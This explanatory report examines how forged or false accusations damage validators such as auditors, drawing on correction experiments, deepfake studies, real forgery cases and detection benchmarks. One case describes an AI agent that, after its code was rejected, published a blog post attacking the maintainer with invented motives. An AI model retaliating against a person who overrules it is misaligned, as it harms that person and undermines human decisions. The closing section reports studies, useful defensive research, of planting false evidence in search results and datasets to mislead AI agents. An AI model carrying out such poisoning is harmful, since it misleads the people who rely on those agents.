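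Cohen and colleagues found that refuted accusations still lowered candidates' ratings when they counted only cases in which participants later recognised exactly which posts they had seen. This suggests that forgetting the refutation does not fully explain the effect. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) propose that people quickly draw a broader conclusion about the person from the alleged act, and that correcting the claim about the act may not change that conclusion. A hospital manager might learn that an auditor's director never took a bribe and still think the director cuts corners.

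Memory does matter for beliefs about facts. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, note that people update their beliefs very well right after a correction but that the change rarely lasts. An auditor that clears its name in March might find that belief in the accusation has partly returned by autumn, when the next contract comes up.

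Cohen and colleagues cite two sets of studies in which people read short stories about an ordinary person's behaviour. Withdrawing an accusation of immoral conduct removed all the damage it had done. In Dan's experiment, a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the harm from the fake videos and in some cases eliminated it.

### Videos that viewers know are fake

Clark and Lewandowsky also ran two experiments that closely resemble the attack on the auditor's director. Participants watched what seemed to be secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Before watching, some read a warning that the video was a deepfake, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and some received no warning. In a control version, noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

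The second of these experiments, with 275 people, also included a genuine version in which an actor spoke the lines. The table gives the share of participants who judged Carter guilty and based that judgement on the video, and the same figures for the 223 people who saw the influencer.

| Confession | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 87% | 63% | 47% |
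| Bribe, genuine video | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 88% | not tested | 56% |
| Eating meat, genuine video | 83% | not tested | 79% |

Only 10% of the control group in the bribery experiment judged Carter guilty on the basis of the video. Warned viewers were still more than four times as likely to do so. Disbelief in the warning explains only part of this difference. In the first bribery experiment, which had 175 participants, 52 of the 75 people who received the specific warning agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

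This finding may have an innocent explanation. Carter was fictional whether or not the video was a deepfake, so participants may have judged him like a character in a film, who is guilty within the story although everyone knows it is made up. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. A hospital manager who learned that the bribe recording was fake would be judging a real person, and might discount the recording more thoroughly.

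Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who claimed she had seen a local politician at the wheel. In both experiments, a warning that the video was a deepfake lowered belief in the politician's guilt, but participants who were warned still rated him more guilty than the control group did, which had read about the accident without seeing the video.

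Spearing and colleagues suggest that a correction leaves a gap in the story, because somebody hit the victim and people who dismiss the only accusation are left with no culprit. If so, a forged recording of a bribe should be hardest to correct after a certified system has failed, when patients have died and the hospital wants to know why the auditor passed it. It should be easier to correct before the contract is signed, when there is no failure to explain.

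The second experiment by Spearing and colleagues comes close to directly testing the effect of discrediting a validator. Before the video played, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. People who heard about the convictions rated the politician as less guilty. The difference in introductions explained about 10% of the variation in guilt ratings, compared with 6% for the deepfake warning, although the comparison is rough because the introductions set a good reputation against a bad one. Together, the warning and the fraud convictions removed only about half of the video's effect.

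The voiceover also lowered guilt ratings among warned viewers, who knew that the woman had never spoken and so had no reason to consider her character. Many people therefore seem to have judged the fabricated witness as they would a real one. The voiceover did not change how fake viewers thought the video was.

Real politicians can lose standing over a video that viewers don't believe. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. One deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the US Capitol, and another showed the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma verbally attacking immigrants. Viewers found both much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politicians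 still fell, most of all among supporters.

A fact-check made these viewers even less likely to believe the videos, but it did not restore the politicians' reputations. This seems to conflict with Dan's result. Perhaps Dan's videos did damage by convincing people, which a fact-check can undo, while the Pelosi and Buma videos did damage even though viewers never believed them. Most of the damage had faded on its own by the end of the week.

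### True scandals that politicians call fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, run with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022, that tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories fake. The experiments used real scandals in which four politicians, two from each party, had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some participants read about the remarks and others watched the footage.

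Participants then saw one of two supposed responses from the politician, except for a control group, which saw none. Both responses called the story fake. One stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed opponents.

Schiff and colleagues found that both kinds of false denial increased support for the politician when the reports were written. Across the pooled experiments, support rose by 0.17 standard deviations when the denial played on uncertainty and by 0.21 when it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of the control group said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. Support rose among opposing voters as well as supporters.

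When the evidence was on video, the lies produced no clear gain in support in three of four tests. In the fourth, in November 2022, a lie that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including the election that had just taken place and growing awareness of deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of fake video made by algorithms fell from 22% in early 2021 to 8% in the later experiment.

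The results are consistent with the model, in which the dividend depends on how easy people think the evidence is to forge. Anyone can type a false quotation, but in 2021 few people could make a convincing fake video. If audiences now think video is as easy to fake as text, footage may give less protection than it did in these experiments.

Calling a story fake may work no better than simply denying it. In an experiment that compared responses, claiming misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologizing. A plain denial produced slightly less support than claiming misinformation, but that difference could be due to chance.

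It is less clear whether people believed the lie. Three of the experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. The last one used a clearer question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. That drop of 8 or 9 points is much smaller than the 56 points in the worked example, probably because one politician's denial does little to change people's estimate of how common forgery is. General trust in the media did not fall.

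Clark and Lewandowsky's results for genuine videos show what might happen if someone other than the accused falsely claimed that a video was fake. A label wrongly calling the bribery confession a deepfake reduced the share of participants who found Carter guilty from 90% to 66%. The general warning also lowered guilt ratings for the genuine video, though it did not clearly make people more likely to call the video fake. A corrupt auditor might therefore benefit from warnings about forgery that never mention the auditor.

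### From politicians to auditors

Much of the evidence against an auditor would be written, such as emails, invoices, test logs and screenshots of chats. Politicians in Schiff and colleagues' experiments could lie successfully about this kind of evidence. A corrupt director has no party to rally but could still appeal to uncertainty, which won politicians support from both sides.

Schiff and colleagues point out that if viewers ignore a false claim that footage is fake, they may also ignore a true one. An honest director who says a video was forged could therefore get no more credit than one who is lying.

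Most hospital staff will never have heard of the auditor's director, so the experiments with invented people are a better guide than those with Pelosi and Buma. Voters who saw the Pelosi video had years of earlier impressions of her, and within a week they had largely returned to them. A manager who first hears of the director through the recording has no earlier impression to return to. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments with unknown candidates, the remaining damage was no smaller after two days than after half an hour. None of these studies tracked opinions of an unknown target for longer than two days.

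Cohen and colleagues found that refuted accusations had less immediate influence on people who relied less on intuition and knew more about digital media, which may describe many members of a hospital purchasing committee. Committee members also have weeks to think and colleagues to argue with, whereas Spearing and colleagues paid their participants about £1 for seven or eight minutes. But skill in medicine or statistics doesn't make someone good at judging recordings, and none of these experiments tested professionals making a decision they would be held accountable for.

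A late forgery is more effective because people react quickly and because, as Gratton and colleagues describe, it gets little scrutiny. The lingering effect of a refuted accusation was about twice as strong immediately after the refutation as half an hour later. A forger who releases a recording on the morning of the signing could therefore do some harm even if the auditor disproves it before noon.

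## Documented cases of forged, altered and planted material

In the experiments, researchers chose the accusation and knew it was false. In real cases, the forger chooses the target, timing and medium, and the victim has to work out what happened and prove it. Court records and forensic reports document a small number of these cases. The earlier ones involved skilled hackers, in one case from a military intelligence service, but by 2024 a school employee could clone a voice.

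### Stolen and altered anti-doping records

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) oversees drug testing in international sport, so spectators rely on it for assurance that winners did not cheat. In July 2016 an investigator it had appointed reported that the Russian state had systematically subverted drug tests around the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Sports federations then kept about 111 Russian athletes out of the Rio Olympics, and the International Paralympic Committee banned the whole Russian team.

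In *US v Morenets* (2018), an indictment filed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, prosecutors charged seven officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The officers allegedly registered web addresses resembling WADA's and emailed staff links to fake login pages. When this did not give them enough access, officers travelled to where their targets were staying and broke into the Wi-Fi there. In Rio they captured an Olympic official's password, which opened part of WADA's database, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*.

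On 12 September 2016 a group calling itself the Fancy Bears' Hack Team began publishing the stolen files. Many were therapeutic use exemptions, which allow an athlete to take an otherwise banned drug for a medical condition. An exemption shows that the athlete followed the rules, but a reader who doesn't know this could mistake it for evidence of doping. The athletes included the gymnast Simone Biles and the tennis players Serena and Venus Williams, according to Reuters' *Doping* (2016). Prosecutors allege that the hackers also altered some of the documents, and that they aimed partly to claim falsely that clean athletes were doping. The hackers contacted about 186 reporters and promoted the resulting articles.

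WADA held the originals, so it could compare them with the published files. On 5 October, 23 days after the first release, it announced that some of the data did not match its database. The security firm FireEye/Mandiant was doing the forensic work, according to SecurityWeek. WADA asked athletes to report any errors. Correcting a record in public would have meant revealing the athlete's real medical history, and an auditor with confidential test logs would face the same difficulty. Meanwhile, according to the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA updates on cyber security breach*, someone impersonating WADA's deputy director general emailed users of WADA's database to say that its president wanted to discuss the hack.

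Identifying the suspects took two more years. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers interrupted four of them outside the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague and recovered Wi-Fi equipment from the boot of their rental car. Data on the equipment showed that it had connected to the network of a Swiss hotel where hackers had broken into a Canadian anti-doping official's laptop in September 2016. The Justice Department announced the charges in October 2018, and the FBI seized the group's websites to limit further exposure. By then the private information of about 250 athletes from almost 30 countries had been circulating, some of it for two years. No jury has tested the charges.

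### A journalist's stolen report

David Satter, an American journalist, has written for decades about corruption and political violence in Russia, which barred him at the end of 2013. In October 2016 he entered his password on a fake Google login page. Later that month CyberBerkut, a pro-Russian hacking group, published documents from his email account.

One altered document was a report on a project that the journalist David Satter ran with Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government. *Tainted Leaks* (2017), by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, compares the altered version with the original. A forger had removed references to Radio Liberty and added articles by journalists who had nothing to do with the project. The changes made it look as if Satter was paying a wide circle of Russian reporters to attack their government. Russian state media presented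 the document as evidence of an American plot to start a revolution.

The Citizen Lab published its comparison in May 2017, seven months after the leak. It also found that the same hackers had targeted more than 200 people in 39 countries. It could not prove who the hackers were, though their methods overlapped with those of groups that other researchers had tied to Russia. The forgery left Satter's reputation in the West largely intact. The Russian journalists whose work the forger had added were at greater risk, because the document made them look like foreign agents in their own country. The Citizen Lab's correction probably reached few of the people who had heard the story on Russian state media.

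CyberBerkut had earlier also published altered versions of documents stolen from the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network. The changes made the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny appear to be taking the foundations' money. The forgery failed because another site, DCLeaks, published the same documents unaltered.

### Files on a priest's computer

Stan Swamy was a Jesuit priest in the Indian state of Jharkhand who defended the land rights of Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples. He also spoke up for young Adivasis whom the police had jailed as Maoist rebels, which made him a validator for people whose word carried little weight in court. Police seized his computer in June 2019, and India's counter-terrorism agency arrested him in October 2020, when he was 83. The agency's evidence included documents from his computer that appeared to link him to a banned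 Maoist party.

A court refused him bail in March 2021. He had Parkinson's disease, caught Covid-19 and died in custody in July 2021 while waiting for a higher court to decide whether to release him.

Arsenal Consulting, an American digital forensics firm, examined a copy of Swamy's hard drive for the defence and reported in December 2022. It concluded that a hacker had controlled the computer since 2014 with NetWire, a cheap remote-access program, and had placed dozens of files in a hidden folder. Arsenal found no sign that Swamy had opened them. The hacker tried to erase the traces the night before the police arrived, which suggests that the hacker knew about the raid in advance.

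The defence had commissioned Arsenal, which reported its findings before the trial began. When Arsenal made similar findings about a co-defendant's laptop, the counter-terrorism agency replied that an Indian laboratory had found no malware on it. SentinelOne, a security company not involved in the case, gave Arsenal some support in 2022 when it described a group that had been sending malware to Indian activists for about a decade.

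Arsenal's report came three and a half years after police seized the computer and 17 months after Swamy died. Planted files are unusually hard to rebut because the police find them on the suspect's own machine, so nobody asks who leaked them. They also need to convince only a prosecutor and a judge, not the public.

### A school principal's voice

In the winter of 2023–24, Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, was looking into a payment that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had approved to Darien's roommate. Eiswert had also raised the possibility of not renewing Darien's contract. Like an auditor, he was about to judge someone who had a reason to discredit him.

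In January 2024 three teachers received an email with a recording in which Eiswert's voice seemed to insult Black students and Jewish families. One of them forwarded it to a student she expected to spread it. A single Instagram post of the clip got more than 27,000 shares. Eiswert's union said AI had generated the recording, but many parents and pupils believed it. The school district put him on leave, he received threats, and police guarded his house.

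The police traced the email account to Darien through its recovery phone number, and the school's network records showed that he had used the network to look for AI tools. Two audio specialists examined the recording. One found traces of AI generation with human editing and added background noise, and the other concluded that somebody had spliced several clips together. Police arrested Darien on 25 April 2024, 14 weeks after the recording appeared.

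A year later he entered an Alford plea to a charge of disrupting school operations, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and received a four-month jail sentence. Eiswert became principal of another school in the county instead of returning to Pikesville, and he sued the school system.

### Invented misconduct by accounting firms

In 2023 the Australian parliament was investigating the consulting industry after partners at the accounting firm PwC misused confidential government tax plans. A group of accounting academics sent the inquiry a submission calling for reform of the large firms. One of them, James Guthrie, had used Google's Bard chatbot to find examples of misconduct, and several of the scandals it gave him never happened.

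The submission accused KPMG of involvement in a wage-theft scandal at 7-Eleven convenience stores and said that partners had resigned over it. It also criticised KPMG's audits of the Commonwealth Bank, which KPMG had never audited. It claimed that Deloitte faced a lawsuit over its audit of Probuild, a construction company, and had falsified the accounts of the British café chain Patisserie Valerie. Deloitte had audited neither company.

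The academics believed the chatbot's claims, and parliament published their submission. The firms recognised the errors because they knew who their clients were, and they complained to the inquiry. By early November 2023 Guthrie had apologised and taken sole responsibility. The firms could not have sued over the submission, because parliamentary privilege protects evidence given to an inquiry.

The accused firms seem to have suffered little lasting damage, but they had in-house lawyers and well-known client lists, which a small AI auditor would lack. A real scandal can also make false claims easier to believe. The submission's stories about PwC's rivals looked plausible because PwC's own misconduct was on the front pages, and they came from professors with no obvious motive to invent them.

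### An AI agent's attack on a code reviewer

Scott Shambaugh decided which changes to accept into the matplotlib software. In February 2026 he rejected one from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, because the project required a human who understood the change to take responsibility for it. The agent then looked through his past contributions and published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy, since he had made similar improvements himself. It attributed the rejection to insecurity and prejudice against AI.

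The post combined accurate details of Shambaugh's record with motives that the agent had made up. It included no forged documents, and the agent did not hide that it was an AI system. Shambaugh published his own account within days, but he estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Many of those commenters had seen the agent's post without the background.

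Someone later contacted Shambaugh anonymously, said they had set up the agent, and denied telling it to write the attack. The project did not accept the code, so if the post was meant to change that decision, it failed. The post did lead to the false quotations in Ars Technica, so within a few days Shambaugh had to correct two AI-generated misrepresentations, one hostile and one accidental.

### Two sham research institutes

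Some operations use the reputations of validators without attacking them. In August and October 2026, OpenAI reported on two such operations from Russia, which were separate and involved different institutes, audiences and methods.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be an expert community in Israel. Its website, registered in February 2025, carried a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia over Western countries. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong names. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and they told it to remove any linguistic signs that they were Russian.

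The institute listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as affiliates. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that none of them had heard of it. UNICEF denied being a partner. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that one professor learned she was on the list only when a reporter called her, and that two of the other supposed experts had died before the institute existed.

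Few people seem to have believed any of it. The social media posts had few views, although the operation's Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operation was exposed 18 months after its operators registered the website, but this did not shut the website down. The institute rejected the accusations, kept publishing and replaced the food scientist's name on the migration article with the name of one of its real authors.

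OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes an operation that ran a Social Research Center, supposedly devoted to relations between India and Latin America, through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the operators hired, paid and directed real researchers under her name. The centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research. Its staff did not know whom they were working for, like the health workers in the CIA's sham vaccination campaign.

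The same operators say that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Peru from an address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education office, telling them to hold events about Ukraine. The instructions called for material on Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles associate with wartime massacres. The operators claimed that some schools complied and sent back photographs. Stories accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to them. The newspapers may therefore have reported real events that schools held because they believed a forged email.

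OpenAI exposed the forgery in October, about five months later. It rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted. It had rated the August operation a low 3. However, much of the evidence comes from reports that the operators wrote for their superiors with ChatGPT's help. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that some of the successes in these accounts had happened without the operators' involvement, and that OpenAI therefore urged caution about the impact they claimed. The press articles are documented, but the number of schools that obeyed the email is uncertain.

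The October report also covers an Iranian operation that relied on editors as validators. Its operators polished articles with ChatGPT and pitched them under seven invented bylines, and small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's judgement that both operations resembled those of "the pre-AI age" and that AI made parts of the work easier.

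Forgers can also impersonate real experts. Between May and June 2026, Sadek and Turner found more than 140 YouTube channels with deepfakes of prominent journalists, academics and business leaders commenting on world affairs (*Pundit by Prompt*, 2026). They could not identify who ran the channels, and some of the operators may only have wanted advertising money. Much of the commentary was accurate, so a viewer could have had no reason to suspect a fake professor before it said something false.

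### A genuine video that a prosecutor called a deepfake

Officials can also wrongly discredit real evidence. In March 2021 Matthew Weintraub, the district attorney of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, publicly accused a mother, Raffaela Spone, of using AI to fabricate compromising images of her daughter's rivals on a cheerleading team. The main exhibit was a video that appeared to show a 17-year-old vaping, which could have cost her a place on the team. She said it was fake.

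Reporters relied on the prosecutor, whose case relied on a police officer who had judged the video with his "naked eye". According to Gizmodo, the officer later testified that he had no training in recognising deepfakes. Spone's lawyers counted more than 6,000 articles linking her to the allegation.

Henry Ajder, a specialist in deepfakes, publicly doubted the story four days after the announcement. He pointed out that smoke and a hand moved across the girl's face, that the face left the frame, and that the resolution was low, which made a fake very unlikely with the tools of the time. A teammate later swore that, on the day of the announcement, she had told the district attorney's office that she had watched a friend film the video. At a hearing in May 2021, two months after the announcement, prosecutors admitted that they could not confirm the video was false. Weintraub was still warning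 about manipulated images in an interview that month.

A jury did convict Spone of harassment in March 2022 for sending anonymous messages to the girls, and she received three years' probation. She appealed, and in January 2023 she sued Weintraub, the police officers and the girl's family for defamation. She said she had received death threats and could no longer work in her field.

The girl's denial succeeded because an authority repeated it. A corrupt auditor could likewise gain much more by persuading a regulator to call a real recording fake than by making the claim alone.

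### Time to exposure, and the forgeries nobody found

| Case | Time to public exposure | What exposed the error or forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-doping records | 23 days for the alterations, 2 years for the suspects | WADA's own database, then seized hacking equipment |
| Satter's report | 7 months | The original document |
| Swamy's computer | 3.5 years after the police seized it | Traces on the hard drive |
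| Eiswert's voice | 14 weeks | Account and network records, with audio analysis |
| Accounting firms | During the inquiry | The firms' knowledge of their own clients |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Days | His own account |
| Burke Institute | 18 months after it registered its website | OpenAI's records of ChatGPT use, then a check of the articles |
| Lima education email | About 5 months | The operators' reports, written with ChatGPT |
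| Cheerleading video | 2 months | Prosecutors' failure to support their claim |

Fabrications were exposed fairly quickly when the target held the original or knew the facts. An auditor would be in this position if someone altered its emails or invented a client. A forged recording of its director would be harder to disprove, because there would be no original to compare it with. At Pikesville, investigators identified the culprit from email and network records, some of which they needed legal powers to get. An auditor would have to persuade the police to investigate, and the 14 weeks taken at Pikesville would be far too long if the hospital signs within one.

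These times are probably too short to represent forgeries in general, because undetected forgeries have no exposure date and so don't count toward the average. If people uncovered ten forgeries out of a hundred, each within three months, the table would show only those ten, and the other ninety would still be on record as genuine scandals. Arsenal could report on Swamy only because his lawyers obtained a copy of his drive. OpenAI found the sham institutes only because their operators used its product, and the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years don't include any that used only other companies' models or no models at all.

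Failed forgeries are missing from the record too. If a hospital deleted a clumsy fake invoice, no court or newspaper would have a record of it. Researchers therefore miss both the most and the least successful forgeries, and the two gaps distort any estimate of the typical harm in opposite directions.

These cases are not enough to estimate the false-accusation rate, f, which requires knowing how many honest validators faced a convincing forgery and how many could have faced one. Case reports cover an unknown fraction of the first group and give no information about the size of the second. Reported cases can also be wrong. A researcher who compiled a list of deepfake attacks in April 2021 would probably have wrongly included the cheerleading video.

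## What forgery costs and how often it is caught

Researchers can measure what a forger needs to make convincing material and how often people or software recognise it as forged. Both affect the false-accusation rate.

### What a forger needs

A voice-cloning program learns a speaker's tone, accent and breathing from a short recording and then reads out any text in that voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) reports that commercial tools need only a few seconds of speech, and that some are inexpensive apps or cloud services. One recorded conference talk by an auditor's director is more than enough. The paper cites a study in *Scientific Reports* in which listeners recognised AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time, and mistook a clone for the real person's voice about 80% of the time.

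Forgers can also fake a conversation, and by early 2024 they could stage a whole video meeting. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, describes a Hong Kong employee who approved large transfers after a call with several apparent senior colleagues, whom fraudsters had created from publicly available video and voice recordings. *Small models, big threats* (2026) simulates a phone fraud with no human caller. One program transcribes the victim's words, a language model writes a reply, and another program speaks it in a cloned voice, all within seconds. In a second scenario, open-source software produces about 100,000 fake images in a month, or one every 26 seconds.

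Forging a chat or an invoice now takes only a written request. For *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 600 such images with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to test whether anyone could spot them. For each image, they wrote a short claim and chose a format, such as a chat window, a receipt or an official notice. They also asked for signs that the image had passed through other hands, such as scanner shadows or glare on a photographed screen. When they built the test, they found no other model that could make such images reliably.

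It is harder to establish what forgers pay than what they need. Ferrara argues that producing one more convincing text, image, audio clip or video costs almost nothing. The argument rests on economic reasoning rather than a list of prices, but it fits the experience of Yang and colleagues, who needed only one more prompt for each new image. Most of their work went into writing the claims and checking the results.

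### How often people notice

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The table gives the share of judgements that were correct. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Medium | Correct judgements | Plausible range (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38% to 83% |
| Video | 57% | 48% to 67% |
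| Images | 53% | 42% to 65% |
| Text | 52% | 37% to 66% |
| All | 56% | 49% to 62% |

Every range includes 50%, so people may have done no better than guessing. A later review of 36 studies on still photographs of faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), found almost the same accuracy, 56.1%, but concluded that people do beat chance. The difference would hardly matter to a hospital, since either way people misjudge more than four faces in ten.

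Practice and software help somewhat. Diel and colleagues found that accuracy rose to 65% in studies of training with feedback, AI support and similar aids, although a review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes (*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*) found mixed results. All these averages also include older fakes, which were probably easier to spot. In experiments with 2,215 people, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) found that fake speeches were harder to recognise with a synthetic voice than with an actor's (*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*).

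Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people make. Someone who calls every image genuine scores 50% on a test where half are fake, but never catches a forgery. Two separate rates avoid this problem. The true positive rate is the share of fakes a checker flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine items the checker flags.

Yang and colleagues measured both rates by showing 20 university students 100 of the forged images mixed with 100 genuine ones. Five students judged each image. The majority flagged 63 of the fakes, a true positive rate of 63%, and 27 of the genuine images, a false positive rate of 27%. Students judging alone flagged slightly fewer fakes (60%) and considerably more genuine images (36%).

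How much to trust such a verdict depends on how common forgeries are. In the experiment, 63 of the 90 images that the majority flagged were fake. If only one image in twenty were fake, the same panel would flag about 32 fakes and 257 genuine images out of every thousand, so nearly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. This would help a corrupt auditor, because the panel would call a genuine incriminating chat fake more than a quarter of the time.

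### What software adds

Yang and colleagues also tested specialised detectors and general AI models on all 600 forged images and 450 genuine ones. The last column of the table applies the earlier model of the accused auditor to some of their results, with a screenshot instead of the recording, a false-accusation rate of 20% and an initial suspicion of 5%. Without any check, the screenshot should raise suspicion to 12%.

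| Checker | Fakes flagged | Genuine images flagged | Suspicion if the screenshot passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive AI (commercial detector) | 75% | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 4% | 27% |
| Sightengine (commercial detector) | 55% | 6% | 20% |
| Majority of five students | 63% | 27% | 20% |
| AI-vs-Real (open-source detector) | 79% | 69% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 0.4% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 2% | 13% |

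AI-vs-Real flags the most fakes in the table, but it also flags more than two-thirds of the genuine images, so its verdicts carry little information. Hive AI is the best of these checkers. If a screenshot passes it, the hospital should be 31% sure that the auditor is corrupt, well below the 68% that the same evidence justified when forgery was rare.

When the general models passed a fake, they cited its orderly layout or template in about two-thirds of their explanations. Making a forgery look like a photograph of a screen lowered the commercial models' detection rate by 11 percentage points compared with a clean image, perhaps because blur and odd angles then have an innocent explanation. Hive AI flagged 95% of these forgeries. Making a forgery look like a fax raised the commercial models' detection rate by 9 points.

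Specialised software also detects other kinds of forgery better than people do. In *Is this real?*, an automatic detector classified still photographs of faces with excellent accuracy, while people were close to chance. But forgers can use detectors too. If each forged image independently has a 25% chance of passing Hive AI, an attacker who makes ten versions has a 94% chance that at least one passes, and can release only that one. The 600 test images came from a single generator, and nobody had selected them to defeat a detector, so detection is probably harder against a determined attacker than the test suggests. Newer detectors may catch more forgeries, although newer generators will also leave fewer traces.

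### More accusations than investigators

When a detector flags evidence against an auditor as fake, somebody still has to trace where the material came from before the auditor can be cleared, as the police did at Pikesville High School. Yang and colleagues advise against accusing anyone of fabrication based on software alone.

Suppose a professional body has three investigators who together work 480 hours a month, and each accusation takes 40 hours to check. They can clear 12 accusations a month. If 100 arrive each month, the backlog grows by 88 a month. The 40 hours is an assumption, but the investigators would have to finish each case in under five hours to keep up.

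Some of the unanswered accusations are true. If 20 of the 100 accusations are genuine and the investigators choose 12 at random, they will reach only two or three genuine ones. If all the evidence consists of screenshots and Hive AI screens them first, it would flag about 60 of the 80 forgeries and probably none of the genuine screenshots. The investigators could then expect 12 cases chosen from the remaining 40 to include six genuine ones. Screening would more than double the number of corrupt auditors they catch, but they would still miss about 14.

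Ferrara calls the added burden of establishing what really happened an "epistemic tax". Honest auditors bear most of it, because a forger loses almost nothing when a forgery fails and can send another.

### When the audience is an AI model

Investigators could use AI models to do some of the checking. A hospital's purchasing officer may also ask an AI assistant whether an auditor is honest, which gives forgers a reason to target the assistant. Several experiments have tested how easily invented evidence misleads AI models.

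In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) created 4,800 false claims from real news articles and had a language model write evidence for them. One copy of the model drafted the evidence, another looked for anything that contradicted well-known facts, and a third rewrote it until the contradictions were gone. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The invented evidence raised the ratings by 93% on average. For the subtlest falsehoods, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91.

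Cruder evidence, written with an earlier method, left GPT-5's rating at 1.72. The model could therefore resist poor forgeries, but another model can easily rewrite them. Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by having a separate model first consider what the evidence was meant to achieve. However, whistleblowers usually want something to happen too, so a model that looks for motives may also distrust them.

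An attacker who cannot put evidence directly into a conversation can put it where an assistant will search. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, gave five AI agents claims to check and tampered with their search results. Without tampering, the agents reached a wrong verdict on 8% of claims. One false passage among ten results raised this to 40%, and five raised it to 58%. The agents were older systems, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may do better.

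False passages written in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents more often than those written as academic prose or rumours. The agents also rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious (14.5%) as when it was confident (6.8%). They could therefore believe a forger who states a claim as fact over an honest auditor who writes that results "suggest" a system is safe.

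The most detailed experiment used newer systems. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered genuine datasets on subjects such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, added a misleading description to each, and made the false versions available to research agents running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts asked the agents to research the subject and did not mention any dataset. In 49.6% of 450 runs, the false data shaped the findings without any caveat. Agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and mostly took it for an honest error.

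Some of the false descriptions also claimed that the genuine datasets, which were the validators here, had flawed methods. Agents that found both versions sometimes repeated this criticism and trusted the false one, so a text file could be enough to discredit the real data. One agent claimed that the false dataset was pre-registered, meaning that researchers had published their plan before collecting the data, although the description did not mention this.

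Provenance is a checkable record of where a file or dataset came from and what was done to it. Gyevnár and colleagues told the agents to look for it with five checks:

- whether credible papers use the dataset
- how many people have downloaded or recommended it
- whether the numbers look abnormal
- whether it agrees with related datasets
- whether someone may have altered it on purpose

In a new set of runs, the false data influenced the results in 77% of cases without these checks and 9% with them. With the checks, none of the 150 runs accepted the false data without a caveat, though the true rate could still be about 2%. Just telling the agents to behave like careful scientists worked less well, and 17% of those runs accepted the false data without a caveat.

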